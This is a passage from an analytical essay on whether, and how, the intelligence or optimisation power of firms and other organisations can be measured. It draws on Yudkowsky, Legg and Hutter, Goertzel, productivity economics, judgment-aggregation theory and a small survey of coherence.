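| Bits per head | 0.00017 | 10 |
| Added by the last person | 0.000014 bits | 10 bits |

On the indivisible task, bits per head fall by a factof about 8,000, even though each person is as able as before. On the separable task they stay at 10 however many people join, so dividing by headcount gives an organisation of 100,000 the same score as any one of its employees. A firm's bits per head therefore mostly reflect what kind of work it does. Hanson was right that one needs the whole curve, because no single ratio could cover both cases when the last person adds roughly 700,000 times as much on the separable task as on the indivisible one.

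The division still fails when people have some skill. If each person can sift 1,000 random candidates and keep the best, one person averages 10.8 bits and the best result from 100,000 people averages 27.4. The crowd again adds between 16 and 17 bits to what one member can do.

Both calculations favour the crowd. The figure of 17.4 bits holds only if somebody can recognise the best of 100,000 guesses without any effort. If nobody can tell a good guess from a bad one and the crowd picks one at random, it scores 1.4 bits, the same as a single person. The figure of a million bits holds only if splitting the job and putting the parts together takes no effort, but real firms employ many managers to do this. Most real work falls somewhere between these extremes, and it takes experiments to find out where.

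### Uncoordinated attempts as the comparison

It is better to ask how far an organisation exceeds what the same number of people would achieve with the same tools and time but without coordinating. This follows Yudkowsky's ordering because both sides have equal resources.

On an indivisible task, if one guess would do at least as well as the organisation with probability *p*, then at least one of N guesses would do so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For rare results this is very nearly N × *p*, so the organisation's score falls by log₂ N bits. A firm of 100,000 people that gets a 30-bit result keeps 13.4 bits, which means a crowd of guessers would have to be about 11,000 times larger than the firm before one could expect it to produce such a result. A firm of the same size with a 10-bit result keeps practically nothing, since 100,000 guessers would almost certainly match it and the firm's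 size alone could therefore explain the result.

The members' skill matters a great deal. If each of them could sift 1,000 candidates alone, the crowd would have made 100 million guesses, and the firm with the 30-bit result would be credited with only about 3.5 bits. An organisation of brilliant people therefore needs a remarkable result before any of it can be credited to the organisation itself.

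The same adjustment separates Yudkowsky's two minds, which division ranked equal. A trillion is close to 2⁴⁰, so if each guess took one operation, the best of a trillion guesses would average slightly more than 40 bits. The 40-bit mind therefore does no better than blind guessing, and the adjustment leaves it with 0.7 bits. The 80-bit mind is compared with only twice as many guesses and keeps 39 bits. If each guess took 1,000 operations instead, both minds would keep about 10 bits more.

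Natural selection is far better than uncoordinated trial and error, though it may be stupid by engineers' standards, as Yudkowsky says. The best of 10⁴⁴ random guesses would provide about 147 bits of optimisation. Each letter of DNA is one of four and takes 2 bits to specify, so this is enough to get about 73 letters right, while even a simple bacterium needs hundreds of working genes. Evolution got much further because it kept partial successes and built on them.

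On separable tasks, one has to decide what "uncoordinated" rules out. Suppose 100,000 people each attempt the whole job alone, and each has time for only one part. If the remaining parts stay blank, the best attempt is worth 10 bits. If people instead pick a part at random and hand it in to a common pool, many duplicate each other's work and about 37 per cent of the parts go untouched, but the pool is worth about 632,000 bits.

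The organisation that assigns every part exactly once beats this pool by 368,000 bits. People picking at random would also cover every part if there were enough of them, on average 100,000 × 12.1, or about 1.2 million. The assignment is therefore worth a twelvefold increase in staff. That is a large reduction in the staff needed, but a numbered list could achieve it. At least for separable tasks, stating the advantage as a number of extra people is less misleading than stating it in bits, because 368,000 bits sounds like an immense feat of intelligence.

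Comparing a firm with its own disconnected members is consistent with how we score people, even though nobody divides a person's score by the roughly 86 billion neurons in their brain. Those neurons would not write a sentence or mend a roof if they were disconnected, so the brain keeps its full score under the same comparison. A hundred thousand people can do a good deal without a firm to connect them, so the firm loses credit for whatever they would have managed without it.

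### What are the inputs worth?

Equal resources are easy to define when organisations use only one kind of resource, such as people or computing operations. But real organisations rarely use the same mix. One may have 50 engineers and a supercomputer while another has 500 clerks, so we need a way to compare these different resources.

Economists take resources into account by using market prices. Yudkowsky objected that prices only pass the problem on to whoever does the valuing, since a society with "stupid hedge funds" will have stupid valuations. Using prices to measure the intelligence of the market itself is circular, because it assumes that the market values things correctly.

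Suppose two isolated economies produce identical goods. In Economy A, an engineer costs 1 unit of money and a machine costs 5. In Economy B, an engineer costs 5 and a machine costs 2.

| | Engineers used | Machines used | Cost at A's prices | Cost at B's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy A | 100 | 10 | 150 | 520 |
| Economy B | 50 | 30 | 200 | 310 |

Each economy is more efficient than the other when measured at its own prices. Choosing between the two sets of prices would require knowing which economy better understands what engineers and machines can do, which is what the comparison was meant to establish. A more capable system might also value things in ways that neither economy has thought of. For example, before nuclear fission was discovered in 1938, uranium was largely a by-product of radium mining, and potters used it to colour glazes.

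The same difficulty appears inside a single system. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that a well-run mind should have nothing to gain by moving resources from one task to another, because it would already have made any move that helped. This gives the mind an internal currency, but an outside observer can't rely on it. If a mind would give up two units of processing for one of memory, Yudkowsky asked, is memory really worth twice as much, or is the mind just bad at using processors? Likewise, a firm may pay its lawyers twice as much as its engineers because the lawyers are worth it, or because it uses its engineers badly.

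Prices can still be useful. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post defined a resource as anything that can serve several goals but, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. Using a resource in this sense means giving up whatever else one could have done with it, and for a small buyer in a large market, the price is a fair guide to what is given up. Prices are therefore good enough for comparing two bakeries in the same town. They work less well for a company large enough to set the local wage, and we can't use them to measure how intelligent the world economy is.

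The commenter also concluded that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. If a firm's ultimate goal is profit, wages and materials have already been subtracted from the result, so dividing by those costs would count them twice. For a firm that wants to cure a disease, the costs have to be accounted for separately because the result doesn't include them.

Knowledge is a separate problem because using it doesn't use it up. Yudkowsky noted that two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and wondered how much resource he would have consumed in writing a unique essay from a thousand unique memories. A chemical company can use the same formula in one plant or in fifty. There is no sensible quantity of knowledge to divide by, but one can give the uncoordinated crowd the same formula and see what it does. Matching inputs one by one requires no prices, but closely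 matched organisations are hard to find, so many pairs will stay unranked.

### Is wealth a kind of intelligence?

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, evidently Hanson, said it was not yet clear how intelligence, defined as efficient optimisation, differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter saw wealth as a way to outsource intelligence, since a person can buy an iPhone designed by clever engineers instead of designing one.

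One might even say that wealth is *stored* intelligence, the accumulated proceeds of good decisions. A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Intelligence in Economics* used information theory to estimate how much a fortune could store, arguing that each doubling of an investor's capital beyond the market return represents one net bit of information that the investor used successfully, or luckily. An investor who beats the market by 25 per cent a year gains about a third of a bit a year. After 50 years, the investor would have about 70,000 times as much money as the market would have provided, an advantage of about 16 bits, which is the information needed to store two typed characters.

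Like other scores in bits, this one doesn't measure how hard the investor had to think. The commenter supposed that a third of a bit might be the net result of hundreds of decisions, barely more than half of them right. But the score does show how loosely the size of a fortune relates to the information behind it. A fortune that merely grows with the market scores zero. Norway's oil fund started with oil that was already under the North Sea, although it took good engineers to get it out. If money were stored intelligence, what a dollar buys should depend on whether any intelligence went into earning it, but a dollar from the fund buys as much as one earned through brilliant decisions.

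The outsourcing view is more accurate, but incomplete. When a company hires a thousand chemists, it applies their intelligence to its goals. But it can buy only the intelligence that is for sale, which for most of history has meant hiring more people. If a firm spends a hundred times as much on equally able people, it gets a hundred times the output on a separable task, but gains less than 7 bits of optimisation power on an indivisible one. The firm also has to know what expertise it needs and how to recognise it, or it may hire the wrong people.

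Much of what money buys involves no outsourced thinking. A company with ten times its rival's cash can sell at a loss until the rival goes bankrupt, and a landowner can collect rent on a site whose value rises because a city grows around it. Knowing a single fact can also make someone more powerful without making them more intelligent. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, somebody imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now do far more than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. If the password consists of eight random lower-case letters, typing it counts as about 38 bits of optimisation. Another commenter described the reverse case, a vastly intelligent AI that would steer nothing because its computer has no means of affecting the outside world.

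Intelligence concerns how well someone chooses among the available options, while wealth mostly adds options. To compare two people's intelligence, one should therefore give them the same options. This is in tension with Yudkowsky's wish that a definition should respect creative shortcuts, such as taking the opponent's queen off the chessboard. Bribing the examiner is also a shortcut, but thinking of the bribe is different from being able to afford it. If both candidates have the money, only thinking of the bribe can give one an advantage over the other.

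We can compare the intelligence of a king and a peasant by having them change places. If the kingdom does better under the peasant, she is the more intelligent ruler, whatever either achieved before. A similar change happens when one company buys another and new managers take over the same factories, staff and patents. If output then rises, that counts in favour of the new managers, provided they didn't bring fresh capital.

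## What a measure for organisations would have to specify

When a king and a peasant change places, the comparison is fair because the kingdom stays the same. A firm can't change places with one of its engineers, or an oil company with a hospital, so to compare them we need a measure that applies to both. Researchers in two fields have built candidates. Theorists of intelligence measure how well a system performs across many tasks, but often ignore the resources it uses. Economists count costs carefully, but usually compare firms in the same line of business.

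### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten existing definitions of human intelligence had in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

> Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent π is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment μ is a task, such as a game of chess, that sends back observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and the total never exceeds 1 in any environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight,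 so a task whose shortest description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

The formula rightly gives narrow experts low scores. Deep Blue gets a high reward at chess and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has brought the highest reward after each observation, because that program can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

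Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. For organisations, the bigger gap is that the score ignores the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left these out on purpose because they considered resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits are superfluous if reality imposes them anyway, and wrong if someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

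The rat example is persuasive if we want to know what a system can do. A government worried about a company's abilities has little reason to care how many people the company needs to exercise them. But the formula treats resources inside an agent differently from those outside it. All agents face the same environments, so any money or tools that a task provides are available to all of them, and a king would have to take the tests without his treasury. The formula makes no adjustment for what is inside the agent, so a firm with 100,000 employees could use all of them on tests that a person would have to take alone.

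### Goertzel's correction for cost

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, modified the formula in two ways. He let the user choose the weights on goals and environments, so that the measure could suit systems adapted to particular surroundings, and he took account of the computational resources used. He called the result efficient pragmatic general intelligence. Leaving out some notation, the version in his later survey, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), comes to this:

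> score = sum over tasks of (weight of the task) × (average of achievement ÷ resources used)

This again divides by resources, one task at a time. Averaging the ratios adds another fault, because it can give a higher score to an organisation that uses more resources for the same results. Suppose two contractors always finish a job worth 1 point. The first always uses 10 units of resources, so it scores 0.1. The second uses 1 unit half the time and 100 units the other half, so it scores the average of 1 and 0.01, which is 0.505. The second scores about five times as high even though it uses 50.5 units on average.

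Goertzel merges memory, time and energy into a single number "for simplicity". Merging them hides the problem of how to value engineers against machines. He also mentions keeping the resources separate and treating lower use of each as a further objective. One system then clearly beats another only if it does at least as well on every count and better on at least one. Many pairs would be left unranked, as with Yudkowsky's partial ordering.

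Goertzel measures breadth separately from performance. He measures, in bits, how evenly a system's efficient performance is spread across contexts. A system that can do only one thing scores 0 bits, while one that performs equally well in eight equally weighted contexts scores 3, even if it performs badly in all eight. We therefore need both numbers to tell a company that does many things well from one that does many things poorly.

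### The cost of blind search

In 2025, Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin proposed comparing the resources a system uses to find a solution with those a blind search would use. Their measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. If a blind search takes a million steps and a system takes a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and the measure is about 10 bits.

In simple cases this ratio agrees with the adjustment for uncoordinated guessers. For the firm of 100,000 people with a 30-bit result, it gives the same 13.4 bits if we count one guess per person. The ratio is more flexible, because we could measure both of its terms in working hours or energy instead of guesses.

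But the number of guesses a blind search needs depends on what the searcher learns along the way. A lock with a ten-digit code takes about 10 billion random guesses to open. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the searcher can find the digits one at a time and needs only about 100. Product development is somewhere in between, since an engineer can test a phone's battery without finishing the phone, but can't be sure that the parts will work together until they are all in place. Two people who make different assumptions about how much feedback the search gives could disagree by many bits about the same company's optimisation power.

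### Testing groups of agents

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed the anytime intelligence test to make this kind of theory practical. It is called "anytime" because an examiner can stop it at any point. According to *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), the test should quickly find the subject's approximate level and then refine the estimate for as long as it runs.

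Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016), in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, adapted the test to groups of software agents. The agents move around a grid that wraps round at the edges, looking for an object called Good and avoiding one called Evil. Both objects move in repeating patterns. An agent gains 1 point for sharing a cell with Good and half a point for being next to it, and loses the same amounts for Evil. The simplest agents look at the neighbouring cells and go wherever the reward is highest. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of 50 moves for each set-up and gave each group of ten the average score of its members. The smallest and largest search spaces they report correspond to grids of about 10 by 10 and 30 by 30 cells:

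| | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| One simple agent | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ten that pool what they see | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Ten that go where the highest bidder chooses | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ten that copy an oracle when they see it | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| An oracle alone | 0.82 | 0.71 |

(The oracle is an agent that knows Good's future movements. An agent that moves at random scores almost exactly zero.)

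Pooling improves the score by 14 per cent on the small grid and makes it five times as high on the large one. The larger gain makes sense because a lone agent on a large grid rarely sees either object, while ten agents in different places are more likely to see one. Still, on the large grid, a single oracle scores more than three times as high as ten simple agents that pool everything they see.

Averaging the members' scores separates the effect of interaction from the effect of group size. Agents can share a cell without reducing each other's reward, so ten agents that ignored one another would average the same as one agent alone. Any improvement therefore comes from interaction. For many real tasks, however, the average would be the wrong score. When ten people search for a lost child, the search succeeds if one of them finds her, even though the other nine did not.

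The group with the oracle has help that the lone agent lacks, because the researchers leave the oracle's own score out of the average but the other agents still benefit from its knowledge. A consultancy whose junior staff copy one brilliant partner would look similarly impressive if we left the partner out of the accounts. Chmait and colleagues also tested learning agents, which trained for 100 rounds before each episode. Agents in a group shared a single table of what they had learned, so ten agents presumably added about ten times as much experience to it as one could. A fairer comparison for a group of ten would be a lone agent with 1,000 rounds of training.

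### Productivity

Economists account for inputs by calculating total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labour, machinery and other inputs. In a common version with two inputs, the denominator is the number of workers to the power *a*, multiplied by the number of machines to the power 1 − *a*. The weight *a* is usually labour's share of costs or a statistical estimate.

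Suppose three factories each make 1,000 chairs a week. The middle columns of this table give their total factor productivity with three different weights on labour:

| | Workers | Machines | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.8 | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A | 80 | 20 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 1 |
| Factory B | 40 | 40 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 1 |
| Factory C | 80 | 40 | 21.8 | 17.7 | 14.4 | 0.75 |

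A beats B if the weight on labour is below one half, ties with it at one half, and loses above that. C is the worst at any weight because it uses as many workers as A and as many machines as B.

The last column comes from data envelopment analysis, which needs no prices and scores each firm against the best output that other firms achieve with similar inputs. A factory that was half A and half B would make 1,000 chairs with 60 workers and 30 machines. That is 75 per cent of the workers and machines that C uses, so C scores 0.75. No combination of the other factories could match A or B with proportionally fewer of both inputs, so A and B each score 1.

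The method is attractive for organisations because it doesn't require us to decide how many machines an engineer is worth. But it assumes that factories can be scaled down and combined, which is reasonable for chair-making but doubtful for a company that spent a decade developing a single drug. It also overrates unusual firms. A factory with 30 workers and 500 machines would score 1 simply because no other factory uses so few workers.

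A score of 1 means only that a firm is as good as the best in the sample. If every chair factory in the world wasted half its inputs, the best would still score 1. To find out whether C is better than unorganised people, we would have to add them to the data. Suppose C's 80 workers, using its 40 machines but working separately, would make 500 chairs. C then makes twice as many chairs as they would with the same inputs, but 25 per cent fewer than the mixture of A and B, which could make about 1,333.

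Productivity gaps between firms could reflect better organisation or something the measure leaves out. If output means sales revenue, a cement works with no competitors nearby looks more productive because it can charge more, even if it makes no more cement than other works with the same inputs. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at manufacturing firms and scored how well the firms monitored their work, set targets and rewarded staff. Firms with higher scores tended to be more productive. This suggests that organisation explains at least part of the gap, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it, since a firm that is productive for other reasons can also afford better managers.

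### Six choices

Nobody designed these measures to test whether firms are superintelligent. Anyone who adapts one for that purpose has to fix:

1. the tasks, and how much each of them counts
2. the baseline, which is what would happen if the system weren't optimising
3. the goal, and how long the system has to reach it
4. the boundary between the system and its surroundings
5. the budget, including assets inherited from earlier years
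6. the comparator, which is whoever the system has to outperform.

A measure would have to specify its tasks and how much each one counts, because the weights alone can decide the result. Suppose a company scores 9 out of 10 for engineering and 1 for conversation, while a person scores 2 and 8. The company wins by 8.2 to 2.6 if engineering makes up nine tenths of the total, but the person wins by 7.4 to 1.8 if conversation does.

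Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. Simplicity seems a particularly poor guide for firms, because running a semiconductor plant would get almost no weight compared with the simplest guessing games.

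An IQ test would be another ready-made set of tasks. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares using one to the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on pigeons. He also admits that his wish to respect creative shortcuts conflicts with having a practical test. This is a drawback of fixing the tasks in advance, but without fixed tasks, a firm's defenders can always choose the ones it is good at. *Superminds Test* (2026), which concerns societies of AI agents, likewise recommends testing groups on structured tasks instead of inferring their intelligence from how busy they look.

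A measure would have to specify a baseline. In the grid test, an agent that moves at random scores zero on average, because Good and Evil cancel out. Universal intelligence has no such zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Firms operate in such environments too. An oil company's profits rise when the price of oil does, so part of its success would have come to almost anyone who owned the same wells.

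A measure would have to specify the **goal** against which it scores an organisation. A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score, but saw that everyone's goal would then be the continued operation of the laws of physics, at which everyone succeeds perfectly. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

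The measure would also have to specify a deadline, because the ranking can depend on it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent earns 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it in round 641. Similarly, a firm that pays out its profits can be ahead of a rival that spends its own on research at one deadline and behind it at a later one.

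A measure has to specify the organisation's boundary. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees makes a million phones and then moves 9,000 of the employees to a contractor. Its output per employee rises from 100 phones to 1,000, although the same people are doing the same work. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) objects that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software, when the result also depends on the environment and the body that carries out the software's instructions. Similarly, a company's plans achieve little without the factories and suppliers that carry them out. We can draw the boundary around the head office or the whole supply chain, but we have to count both the resources used and the results produced by everything inside it.

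A measure has to specify the organisation's budget, including the time allowed, because without a time limit exhaustive search will score highest. The budget also has to include resources that cost nothing this year because someone paid for them earlier. For example, a shop that owns its building pays no rent, but its budget should include the rent it could have charged a tenant.

Inherited knowledge can be an even bigger advantage. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers, as long as it does well. A fast-food franchise comes fairly close to using such a table, because its manual contains answers to most of the problems its staff will face. If we want to judge the franchise's own intelligence, its competitor should get the manual too.

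### Who should the firm be compared with?

The comparator has the largest effect of all. Take an invented company whose 1,000 engineers solve 400 design problems a year. Reasonable people could report any of the following:

| Comparator | Problems solved in a year | The company's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer with personal savings | 0.2 | 2,000 times |
| One engineer with the company's budget | 320 | 1.25 times |
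| The same 1,000 engineers working separately | 250 | 1.6 times |
| A rival with equal inputs | 380 | 1.05 times |

The first row is the comparison people make when they say that no individual could build a smartphone. It is useful for thinking about power, since a person in a dispute with the company has only personal savings to draw on. But almost any employer of 1,000 engineers would pass this test, even a badly run one.

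Giving the individual the company's budget, to make the comparison fairer, turns the table's second row into a comparison between two firms. The engineer's sensible plan would be to spend the money on hiring about 1,000 other engineers, renting offices and appointing some managers, which would mean running a firm.

The more freely the engineer can spend the money, the less the comparison is about an individual. If the rules forbid hiring, most of the money is useless. The engineer can buy a better laboratory and perhaps solve half a problem a year, which is close to the result in the first row. If the rules allow contractors, the engineer can assemble the same workforce under a different legal arrangement. If they allow spending on AI systems instead of people, the engineer can direct a group of machines, which is also a collective.

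This leaves a comparison between an established organisation and a new one. The established company has working routines and people who know whom to ask, while the new one has to develop these from scratch. The gap between 400 and 320 is an estimate of what those routines and that knowledge are worth. It may interest a buyer, but it doesn't show that the company can out-think a person.

The same engineers working separately are a better comparator for the claim that organisation creates intelligence. Chmait and colleagues in effect use this comparator for their groups of agents. With real employees, we have to decide which of the company's resources they keep. If they lose access to the laboratory, part of the company's advantage comes from owning one. If they all keep access but nobody schedules its use, they get in each other's way, and part of the advantage comes from having a timetable.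 Outperforming the separate engineers is also not enough to make a company superintelligent, since two people who carry a sofa together also do far better than two who try separately.

A rival firm with equal inputs is the easiest comparator to find, and it suits questions about management. But this comparison can't show whether a firm is superintelligent, because if every large firm were superintelligent, the average one would still look average beside its rivals.

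If we equalise total working time instead of money, a person can have the same resources as a group without becoming a firm. Matching a thousand engineers who work for a year would take one engineer a thousand years, but an experimenter can give five people one day and another person five days. The individual doesn't have to explain anything to colleagues and can use on Friday what she learned on Monday, while the group has five people's knowledge and its members can catch one another's mistakes. This comparison doesn't count finishing sooner as an advantage, so it would be wrong for a task with a deadline, but it shows whether five people reach a better answer than one person with the same total working time.

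## Whether the firm is what does the optimising

Comparing a company with a person assumes that the company is a single agent with a goal. Optimisation power makes sense only relative to a preference ordering, so a company without a preference ordering has no optimisation power. Even if a company has one, its results may be due to its founder, its industry or the wider economy.

### Three directors and a factory

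Suppose a board agrees to build a factory if, and only if, demand will grow and the company can afford the loan. The three directors vote as follows:

| | Will demand grow? | Can the company afford the loan? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board is inconsistent even though each director is consistent. Its rule and its first two answers together commit it to building the factory, but it has voted not to.

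List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting to other rules, such as requiring two thirds of the votes. No voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views and treats all members alike and all questions alike.

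A company therefore has to give up one of these conditions. It can stop treating members alike and let one person settle any contradiction. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly give their directors this authority, though shareholders can revolt. Or the company can rely on its members' views lining up from left to right, with all the yes votes on each question at one end. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. In both cases the company's views are consistent because they are one person's views.

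The remaining option is for the group to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. This can produce a decision that no member supports. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose buying the device. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so the company gives up the pay rise and buys it.

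Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that groups which reason this way are agents in their own right. He also points out that the problem arises over time. If a board promises a dividend in January and approves a factory in June, those decisions may force it to borrow in September, even if most directors oppose borrowing. This is probably the best argument for treating the company itself as the decision-maker, because nobody could predict the loan by asking the directors what they want.

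Voting on the premises works only if people vote honestly. Suppose director A thinks demand will grow but doesn't want the factory. If the board votes only on the premises, A can block the factory by claiming that demand will fall. Experienced directors know this, so their votes on the premises may really be votes on the factory.

Rankings have a similar problem. Suppose the directors have to choose between expanding, standing still and selling the company:

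| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Expand | Stand still | Sell |
| Director B | Stand still | Sell | Expand |
| Director C | Sell | Expand | Stand still |

One majority prefers expanding to standing still, another prefers standing still to selling, and a third majority prefers selling to expanding. These preferences form a cycle rather than an ordering, and Yudkowsky denies in *Optimization* that a system going round such a cycle is optimising anything. In practice the chair would end the cycle by putting two options to the vote and then matching the winner against the third. Each option wins under one of the three possible voting orders, so the chair effectively chooses the outcome.

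Some apparent cycles are harmless. A commenter on *Optimization* imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner chooses something different each time, because a meal makes the book more attractive. A company that centralises its purchasing, hands it back to the branches and centralises it again may have circular preferences, or its circumstances may have changed each time.

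### Managers and owners

Boards decide only a few things by vote. Managers decide most of the rest, and their interests may differ from those of the owners.

Suppose a chief executive owns 1 per cent of her company and is considering a project with an even chance of gaining $300 million or losing $100 million. On average the project earns the owners $100 million. Her own shares would gain $3 million or lose $1 million, but if the project fails she will also lose her job, which is worth $5 million to her. On average she would lose $1.5 million, so she turns the project down. If an investor owned a hundred companies with the same opportunity and the same kind of chief executive, the companies would together forgo an average of $10 billion.

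The company made a mistake by the owners' ranking but chose correctly by the chief executive's. Owners can narrow the gap with share options, audits and supervision, but these all cost money and none removes it.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives an extreme example. If a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the company would get most of the benefit, but the people who arranged the murder would bear most of the legal risk. The article concludes that corporations don't meet the conditions for maximising a consistent utility function. It adds that the humans inside them don't either, so a standard that excluded companies for this reason would also exclude people.

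### Markets without a utility function

Disagreement doesn't necessarily make a group foolish. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that a financial market can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function. Exploiting a system here means leading it through a series of trades that leaves it with the same holdings but less money. Traders in an efficient market won't allow this. But what the market chooses depends on how wealth is distributed among them, which prices don't reveal.

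For example, suppose Alice spends two thirds of her money on peppers and the rest on mushrooms, while Bob does the opposite. Peppers and mushrooms cost $1 each, and Alice and Bob have $90 in total. If Alice has $60 and Bob has $30, together they buy 50 peppers and 40 mushrooms. If Bob has $60 and Alice has $30, they buy 40 peppers and 50 mushrooms. A single shopper with $90 who preferred one of these baskets to the other would buy it in both cases. A company's spending may likewise depend on whether engineering or marketing controls more of the budget.

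Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputed this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), which is based on a real conversation. He thought a market could have preferences about who gets what, not only about totals. Wentworth answered with two offers. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so together they pass up a net gain of 2 peppers. Soares replied that sensible people would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper.

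Wentworth came round to this view. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author, David, argue that members of a group have an incentive to sign contracts until the group behaves as if it had one utility function. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John won't swap mushroom for anchovy, and David won't swap anchovy for pepperoni. If each gives up his veto with some probability, and they set the probabilities so that anchovy comes up as often as before, the only effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both prefer.

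Wentworth and his co-author assume that both people have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and their argument works only if the contract is binding. A commenter under *Why Not Subagents?* objected that they consider only one decision rule, in which members veto anything that looks worse at the moment, and that other rules avoid the loss without completing the group's preferences.

Firms can make such bargains more easily than markets can, because employment contracts, bonuses and budgets already trade one member's wishes against another's. A company may therefore come closer to having a single preference ordering than the market it sells in. But that ordering would be a compromise, and it might be renegotiated when, for example, a new head of marketing arrives.

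### A survey of coherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google, studied how consistently organisations pursue goals by asking people for their judgements. His 14 subjects were acquaintances who had or were studying for a PhD. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people, including one who had written a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the second group how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it was "not a hot mess". He didn't tell any of the subjects his hypothesis.

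The organisations that people ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The same was true of living creatures and machine-learning models.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment, and its results are weakest on coherence, which matters most here. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of plans. The rankings also don't help to show that companies are cleverer than people, since at least one rater put every organisation above every individual simply because organisations are made of people. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tests AI models and not organisations.

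Even if the finding is right, incoherent organisations can be very effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. A start-up with 10 units of capability that applies 90 per cent of them to its goal gets 9 units of effect, while a corporation with 10,000 units that applies 20 per cent gets 2,000. A commenter under *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* made the same point about Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but is far more capable.

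For organisations, Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring incoherence as the fraction of headcount, money or time that doesn't go towards the mission. This would be more objective, though he admits it is unclear how to count things like fundraising. It also wouldn't distinguish failing in a consistent direction from failing at random, as he does for AI systems. A company that overspends on its head office every year has a goal, even if it isn't the owners', whereas one that overspends one year and neglects the building the next may have no goal for its offices.

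### Goals that predict well enough

By Yudkowsky's test, we can treat a company as an optimiser if stating its goal shortens the description of what it does. An approximate goal can do that, so the company's goal doesn't have to be perfectly consistent.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions, each between two equally likely options, so that listing them takes 1,000 bits. Describing its goal takes another 100 bits. If the goal correctly predicts 80 per cent of the decisions, an efficient code can list them in 722 bits, for a total of 822 including the goal. Stating the goal therefore shortens the description, even though the company acts against it one time in five. If the goal predicts only 55 per cent, the total is 1,093 bits, which is longer than listing the decisions without it.

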